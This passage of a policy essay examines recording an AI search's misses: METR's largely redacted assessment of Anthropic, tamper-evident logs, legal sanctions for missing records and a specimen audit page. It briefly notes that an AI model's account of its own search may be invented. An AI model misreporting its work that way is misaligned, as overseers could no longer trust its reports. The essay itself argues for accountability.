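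The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and parties can agree to disclose more. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts it with *James v. Cerebras*, in which the two sides agreed in advance to disclose their AI prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. While the terms are still being negotiated, each side wants something from the other. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had negotiated their terms in 2023, and by the time they asked for the figures, LinkedIn had no reason to agree.

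### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI developers seldom face an opponent who can demand their records, so outsiders usually need an invitation to see them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

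This was a large improvement on earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Under the new terms, quoted by Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look Under the Hood*, Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

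In November METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study concerned the pace of progress, not what a system had missed, but it is the clearest recent example of an outsider reading a developer's private records and being unable to publish most of what mattered. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

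METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for this study. It said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster.

Some of the evidence in such a report is public. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, though METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. A reader who accepts only this evidence can conclude that progress has probably sped up, but not by how much.

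For the rest, the reader has to trust METR. There are some grounds for doing so, because METR hasn't approved everything Anthropic reported, and an evaluator that did would give the public no information, however much access it had. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

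The access also showed that the public summary differed from the private record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both statements can be true, but the public one sounds much more certain.

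METR's estimate already takes the redacted evidence into account, so a reader who raises the estimate because of the redactions is counting that evidence twice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case for acceleration than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

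METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This notice helps readers tell a report with small gaps from one with large gaps, which buyers can't do when a company doesn't disclose that it left anything out. But METR can give notice only of what it saw, not of documents it didn't know existed. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR's access was therefore closer to reading the raw log than to running new queries.

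In November, a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the unredacted report but accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company. A milder option that would still help is to let another evaluator read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would tell Anthropic's competitors almost nothing.

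### Testers without an invitation

Many researchers test AI systems without asking the developer. A service's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company can close the account of anyone whose requests look like an attack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly.

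A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also isn't clear that measuring how many tumours a medical AI misses counts as "security research". Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests, so a hospital that wants to tell others how many sepsis cases its alarm missed should check for such a clause before signing.

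### What a hash proves

Anyone who receives a log also needs to know whether its owner has changed it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method, nobody can in practice make another file with the same hash. An operator can give a log's hash to an outside timestamping service without revealing the log. If the log still produces that hash a year later, it existed by the date on the timestamp and hasn't changed since.

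A log whose hash matches may still have been incomplete when it was hashed. If an operator runs 100 scans, deletes the records of 40 that missed planted faults, and hashes the other 60, the hash will match at every later check.

A developer can register a test in advance by submitting only a hash of its plan, keeping the plan secret so that competitors can't copy it, and revealing it with the results. But it could also register 20 plans that predict different results and reveal only the one that turned out right. The registry therefore needs to show how many hashes each developer has registered and require the developer to reveal every plan by a fixed date.

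An *append-only log* accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. One common design includes in each entry the hash of the previous entry, so deleting entry 37 breaks the link from entry 38. The operator could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later hashes, unless someone outside already has one of the originals. If the operator deposits the latest hash with an outside custodian every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last deposit, but if it makes a single deposit at the end of the project, it can rewrite the whole log first. The custodian should also hold an encrypted copy of the log, because a hash can't restore a deleted log.

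Web browsers already rely on such logs. A secure website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and since 2018 Google's Chrome has rejected new public certificates without evidence that the operators of public append-only logs have recorded them or promised to. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in their name. The system works because an unlogged certificate is useless to its owner. Failed queries lack this protection because nobody has to present them, so an AI system's operator loses nothing by leaving them out.

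### Checking that nothing is missing

To detect missing entries, an auditor needs a count that the operator doesn't control. If a company pays a supplier for each request to an AI model, the supplier's billing records should show how many requests the company made. If they show 10,000 and the log contains 9,400, the auditor can ask the company to explain the other 600, though some may be automatic retries after a network error.

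A *gateway*, a program that every request must pass through, can provide the same count. It can also number each request before anyone knows the answer, so deleting an entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The agency that runs a face database could operate a gateway for all the police forces that search it.

These counts don't reveal what was in the missing entries, and some operators can avoid them. A developer that tests its own model on its own computers receives no bill and may be able to bypass the gateway. Records of computer time would show that the machines were in use, but not whether they were running a safety test.

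Auditors can also submit their own queries and later look for them in the log. A few dozen may be enough if the operator deletes many entries at random, but a dishonest operator will be more selective. Suppose 2% of queries are misses and the operator deletes half of those. Only 1% of entries disappear, so the auditor would need about 300 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of catching a deletion.

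An auditor can test the record much more efficiently by submitting queries that the system will probably miss, such as a picture of someone in the database, blurred enough that the software has already failed to match it in a trial. If the operator deletes half of all misses, five such queries have a 97% chance of exposing the deletions. This works only if the operator can't recognise the test queries, so they should arrive through ordinary accounts at ordinary times. The auditor also needs to be able to show that the system received them, or the operator can claim that a network fault stopped them from arriving.

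### Privacy and trade secrets

Hashes can also protect the privacy of innocent people whose pictures appear in a log of face searches. The operator can put a hash of each picture in the log and keep the picture itself encrypted elsewhere. Someone who has the original file can confirm that the police searched for it. For names and phone numbers, a plain hash gives little privacy, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each item before hashing it prevents this. If a court orders the operator to open one entry, the operator can reveal that entry's random number without exposing the others.

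Trade secrets are a serious objection to publishing source code, but a much weaker one to publishing the number of misses. A competitor could use that number in an advertisement but couldn't copy the product from it. Operators could usually disclose counts and test results to everyone who relies on a system, and show the code only to an expert under a protective order.

A protective order can keep defendants in other cases from learning about defects that an expert finds. In the FST case, Judge Caproni's order let Adams read the code but barred the parties from sharing or discussing it, although the medical examiner had used the same program against defendants in more than a thousand other cases. She lifted the order in October 2017, more than a year after her original ruling, after ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code. A protective order could instead let the expert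 tell the judge about any defect that might affect other defendants, and the judge could warn them without publishing the code.

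## Should reliance depend on the record of misses?

Outsiders can check whether a record is complete only if somebody kept one, and a reliance condition would give people a reason to do so. The argument for the condition has four premises:

1. The weight of many findings depends on the search behind them.
2. The party that ran the search controls the record.
3. People usually can't rebuild a record that nobody made at the time.
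4. People will keep a record if not having one costs them something.

Conclusion: people should not rely on a finding without the record.

All four premises are roughly true, but they don't quite establish the conclusion. They support some penalty for failing to record what the system missed, and a ban on using the finding is only the harshest option. Each premise also has exceptions, and in those cases a ban would do more harm than good.

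### Findings that other people can check

In an earlier example, a scanner searched a hundred files and flagged one, and the hit had a 45% chance of being right. Suppose an engineer then tries to make the program fail in the way the scanner described. The attempt succeeds for 95% of real faults and 0.1% of false ones. If it succeeds, the chance that the fault is real rises above 99%, so the log of the other 99 scans no longer matters for this hit.

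Suppose a face search also has a 45% chance of having found the culprit, and the police show the photograph to a witness. The witness would recognise the real culprit 80% of the time, but would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. If the witness says yes, the chance rises only to 62%, so the defence still needs the log.

A finding should therefore be exempt if other people can check it without the log and a false finding would almost always fail the check. A software fault that anyone can reproduce qualifies, as does a proof in Lean. Agreement from a similar AI model isn't a sufficient check, because that model may repeat the first one's mistake.

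The exemption should cover the finding but not claims about coverage. A company that writes "line 212 lets anyone read the password file" needs no log, because readers can check that line. It does need one if it adds that it found no other serious faults, or that its tool catches 90% of them, because checking line 212 can't confirm either claim. A clean safety test is a claim about coverage, so it should never be exempt.

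### What people can rebuild later

The party that ran the search doesn't always control the record. For example, a developer that wanted to cite its Chatbot Arena score could point to LMArena's count of the versions it had entered. Anyone can scan open-source software such as curl. But most police searches and company safety tests leave no record outside the organisation that ran them.

An operator can rebuild only some parts of a missing record. If it never estimated recall, it can usually still do so by planting targets or reading a sample of the discard set, provided it has kept the same version of the system and the material it searched. But no later test will show how many times it ran the search before getting the answer it reported, or why it abandoned the other runs.

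*Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026), a study of software for building AI agents, reports that the researchers threw out five entire runs. Four had stopped while collecting data, and the fifth failed because a program rejected valid data. The researchers corrected their code and started again each time, but they did not change the question, the tasks or the thresholds. They also disclosed that a careless search had shown them fragments of the excluded results, which they say they did not use. Readers can judge from this account whether the failures gave the researchers a chance to steer the result, but they would not learn about the failures by repeating only the final run.

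*MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for testing language models in high-stakes work, makes this kind of record routine. A team fills in a card after every round of testing, including rounds that don't lead to a release. The cards then form "a history of what was tried, not a record of what succeeded". This helps the team as well as outsiders, because a colleague who later proposes a similar setup can see why the team dropped the earlier one.

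### How much a missing record has to cost

Suppose a finding is worth 10 to an operator if the record of misses is clean, but only 2 if it shows many. The operator expects, before the search, a 70% chance of a clean record, so a finding with a record is worth 7.6 on average. If people discount findings without a record by 10%, a finding without one is worth 9, and the operator won't keep a record. The operator does better by keeping one only if the discount exceeds 24%.

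That discount wouldn't stop the operator from deleting a bad record after seeing it. By then the operator is comparing 2 with the value of an unrecorded finding, so only a discount of more than 80% would protect the record. If an outside custodian receives a copy of the log as the search runs, the operator can't delete the record, and a discount of just over 24% is enough.

The penalty also has to fall on someone who can improve the record. A hospital can't log its supplier's tests, but it can refuse to buy a system that comes without those logs. Penalties work less well in the police. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), Jonathan Fisher's report for the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, describes a "disclosure last" attitude, in which officers treat disclosure as something to add at the end of an investigation. The job of disclosure officer often goes to whoever is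 last in the room. Disclosure problems caused more than 4,000 cases to end without a conviction in the last quarter of 2023 alone, so the consequences of failure are already serious, but they fall mostly on victims and the public. An officer who forgets to record a failed search in January may have moved to another job by the time the case collapses. Software that logs every search automatically would probably help more than a heavier penalty.

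### Human investigators

Human investigators rarely keep a record of what they missed, so it may seem unfair to demand one from AI. A detective who looks through an album of photographs doesn't estimate the chance of having overlooked the culprit. The lawyers in the 1985 document experiment did not know they had missed most of the relevant documents.

English investigators are already supposed to record much of what they search, though. Henseler's *From Crime To Court* summarises the 2018 version of the Crown Prosecution Service's manual, under which investigators should record every search of digital material, its date, who ran it and the terms they used. They should also log the main judgments they made while refining the search, and explain why they left any hits unread. Henseler, who worked for a company that sells software for this purpose, admits that explaining unread hits may be cumbersome.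 The article's sample search terms for a fraud case include "bad", "fine" and "budget", which would match many innocent emails.

There are two good reasons to expect a more complete log from an AI system than from a person. Keeping such a log is tedious for a person, but software can do it as a by-product of the search. Also, a defence lawyer can question a detective under oath about what they tried, but an AI model's account of its own search may be invented, so the log has to take the place of testimony.

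These reasons apply to the log but not to the estimate of misses, which takes about the same work whether people or an AI system did the searching. Suppose lawyers reading by hand find 60 of every 100 relevant documents and an AI system finds 85. If only users of AI have to estimate and disclose their misses, some firms will go back to reading by hand to avoid that work, and will miss 40 of every 100 documents instead of 15. The duty to estimate misses should therefore apply to both methods.

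### Too much to read

Reading a log of 10,000 queries takes about four working weeks at a minute per entry. English lawyers have had a similar argument over whether to give the defence the "keys to the warehouse", meaning access to everything the investigators gathered. The largest investigation at the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, holds 48 million documents.

Fisher sees advantages in giving the defence access to all the files. Defence lawyers know best what would help their client, and prosecutors would no longer have to describe every item. A defendant who saw that nothing in the files helped might also plead guilty sooner. But Fisher rejects the idea, as an earlier review did in 2011. Legal aid pays for the defence in 86% of Crown Court cases, and the firms that do this work couldn't afford to read everything. Prosecutors would still have to read it all to build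 their case and remove private information, so the state would pay twice for much the same work.

These are good reasons not to hand over all the material searched, but the record of a search can be much smaller. A page of totals takes a few minutes to read, and the reader can then ask for particular entries, such as runs that staff stopped by hand. Operators shouldn't be able to meet the condition by sending a million lines of log instead. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers liability for defective products, lets courts require a company to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the effort is proportionate.

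Writing the page can waste a lot of time if nobody uses it. In 2023 the police in England and Wales spent the equivalent of 306 officers' working year on files and schedules for cases that went no further than the Crown Prosecution Service. A reliance condition wastes less time than a general duty to disclose, because the software logs every search and the operator has to write the page only when someone wants to rely on the result.

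The form also has to be short. The Home Office refused to require early disclosure meetings between police and prosecutors in every case, and warned that a rigid deadline for disclosure management documents could lead prosecutors to write worse ones. Reuel and colleagues let evaluators leave fields blank, partly because earlier forms and checklists had not caught on. But if every field is optional, people will leave the embarrassing ones blank, so a few compulsory fields would be better than a long optional list.

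### Dangerous details and urgent uses

Some records would help attackers. A failed safety test may include a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Attackers could even use a list of files that a code scanner never reached to decide where to look for vulnerabilities.

Most of these details can stay private without hiding the failure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* recommends a documented timetable for fixing flaws that attackers could use immediately, followed by a public account where possible. It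 also warns institutions against treating their own agreement to withhold information as a legal ban on disclosing it.

Publishing the number of tests and failures is seldom dangerous. A breakdown by type is an exception, because "the scanner missed most of the faulty password checks" is useful to an attacker until someone repairs them. The owner of the code should get the breakdown immediately, and the public can get it after the repairs.

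Urgency is a good reason to act before the record of misses is ready, but the record should still be completed. If the police get a match while looking for a kidnapped child, they should follow it up at once. The software will have logged the search anyway, and someone can write the summary within a few days. The police would need that summary before using the match to charge anyone.

People will be tempted to call everything urgent, so an operator should have to publish how often it used this exception and how often no record followed. A company's own release date isn't an emergency. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which would help readers spot a rushed test.

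### What should happen when the record is missing

| Consequence | Effect | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nobody may use the finding | Strong reason to keep a record | May suppress a true finding |
| Adverse inference | People assume the missing record was unfavourable | Little to gain by deleting a bad record | Harsh on someone who lost it by accident |
| Reduced weight | People may use the finding but should trust it less | True findings stay in use | Few people know how much to discount |
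| Delay | Use waits until the record arrives | The cost ends when the operator complies | Dangerous in emergencies, and endless if nobody can rebuild the record |
| Fine | The operator pays, but people may still use the finding | Doesn't punish people who need the finding | A rich company may prefer to pay |

American and European law treat adverse inferences differently. Federal courts in the United States used to disagree about whether carelessness was enough to justify one. Since December 2015, a judge in a civil case may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them (*Rule 37(e)*, 2015). Allman (2024) calls this "specific intent". If the party was careless, the judge may only repair the harm, for example by barring some of that party's evidence or letting the jurors hear about the loss.

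The American rule would do little to ensure that records of misses exist. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, it applies to information that a party lost but should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit. It would not cover a developer that never logged its failed runs, because there would be no record to lose.

The EU directive is tougher on companies. It applies to products, including software, that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Nobody has to show that the company meant to hide anything. When judging defectiveness, courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so, which would apply to an alarm that missed a patient's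 sepsis.

However, the company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never measured its system's misses could say it has no such evidence. The claimant would then have to use another provision, which requires the court to presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is so complex. This helps claimants, but it would be simpler to treat a missing estimate the same way as a hidden one.

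### Matching the consequence to the use

In a criminal trial, a judge is justified in excluding the results of an AI search when the search was the only link between the defendant and the crime and nobody kept a record of it, as in Johnson's case in Maryland. This may sometimes let a guilty person go free. If the police have the log but never estimated recall, the judge can postpone the trial and order a test. If they lost a small part of the log by accident, telling the jury should be enough.

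The condition should bind only the prosecution. Fisher quotes two senior English judges who reviewed disclosure sanctions in 2012 and warned that excluding defence evidence could lead to an innocent person being convicted. A defendant who uses AI to find a text message that supports an alibi should be able to show it to the jury without a log of what the AI missed, and the prosecution can check whether the message is real.

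Financial penalties don't suit criminal trials. A police force would pay a fine out of public money, and the 2012 review found that making a lawyer pay for wasted costs could cost much more than the sum at stake. Fisher could not find a new sanction that would be fair to both privately funded and legally aided defendants. The report instead encourages judges to use their existing powers, including ordering the officer responsible to explain the failure in court, which would at least affect someone who could have kept the record.

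American federal courts may eventually adopt Rule 707, a draft rule for evidence produced by machines. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on the draft for now and planned further study (*Report to the Standing Committee*). LCJ, a group that campaigns on court rules, describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

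For a product release, delay is usually best. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers that its law covers, so a company in a hurry might well pay it. If the company can't release its model until it produces the record, it loses sales every day it goes without one. Even a company that failed to log its earlier tests needn't wait long, because it can run them again with the log switched on and state that it didn't record the earlier runs.

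A hospital needs one rule for when a sepsis alarm goes off and another for when it stays silent. If it goes off, doctors should examine the patient, whether or not the supplier has recorded the cases the alarm missed. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of sepsis, and the alarm goes off for 10% of patients without sepsis. If the alarm catches 60% of cases, its silence lowers the patient's risk to about 5%. If nobody knows how many cases it catches, staff should act as if the risk were still 10%. Without a record of misses, patients would still get extra care when the alarm goes off, but the hospital couldn't use its silence as a reason to check less often. The hospital can also refuse to pay the supplier until it provides the record.

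A published benchmark score seldom decides anyone's treatment or freedom, so it is enough to give the score less weight when the developer won't let the number of versions it tested be published. The organisation that runs the leaderboard could do this automatically by subtracting two standard errors from the score, which is about what the best of 27 equally good versions would gain by luck. A developer that had tested only one version would have good reason to agree to publication.

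### A specimen record

The page below describes an invented AI audit of a company's payment software. No one has adopted its format, but several of its fields come from published proposals. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the exact version of the model and the number of runs. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* asks for the claim the evaluators tested and the limits on disclosure. *MERCI Cards* distinguishes between figures that a computer can calculate and choices that people have to explain, such as a change of method.

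| Field | Entry | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The audit found 40 faults. The auditor doesn't claim to have found them all. | Yes |
| Scope | Memory errors and faulty access checks in 3,900 files. The audit left out 300 files written by other companies. | Yes |
| System | Exact versions of the scanner and model, with settings and full instructions | Yes |
| Runs | 11,700 planned, three for each file; 11,466 completed | Yes |
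| Runs abandoned | 234. Of these, 180 timed out, the model refused 42, and staff stopped 12 that had loaded an old copy of the code. No run succeeded on 21 files. | Yes |
| Hits | 64 reports. Engineers confirmed 30 memory errors and ten faulty access checks. | Yes |
| Planted targets | An outside engineer planted 50 faults in a copy of the code. The scanner found 23 of 25 memory errors and 12 of 25 faulty access checks. | Yes |
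| Sample of the discard set | An engineer read 200 of the 3,821 files with no reports and found one fault. | Only if there are no planted targets |
| Estimated misses | About three memory errors (range 1 to 10) and 11 faulty access checks (range 5 to 23) | Yes |
| Changes made midway | After 1,200 runs, staff reworded the instructions to reduce false reports and started again. The totals above leave out those 1,200 runs. The planted-target test used the new wording. | Yes |
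| Who holds the log | The auditor. An outside custodian has an encrypted copy, and the company can inspect it for five years. | Yes |
| Details withheld | Only the company receives the names of the 21 unscanned files. | Yes |
| Cost | $6,400 and 90 hours of engineers' time | No |

The scanner found 35 of the 50 planted faults, or 70%, but that figure alone would mislead the company because the scanner caught 92% of the memory errors and only 48% of the faulty access checks. After repairing the 40 known faults, the company should probably pay someone to examine its access checks again, along with the 21 files that no run completed. The company would not have known about those files if the auditor had reported only the number of hits.

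The sample of the discard set adds less. One faulty file in 200 gives an estimate of about 19 in the whole set, but the true number could be anywhere from one to about 105. An auditor who has planted targets can therefore leave the sample out. The sample is still worth taking if the company can afford it, because an engineer reading real files may find a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

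If the auditor left an essential field blank, the company's response should depend on which field it was. If the planted-target results were missing, the company could ask for the test and wait a week. If the auditor hadn't recorded the abandoned runs, nobody could recover them, and the company would need a new scan before telling its customers that the whole program had passed an audit. It could repair the 40 faults in the meantime, because its own engineers can reproduce them all.
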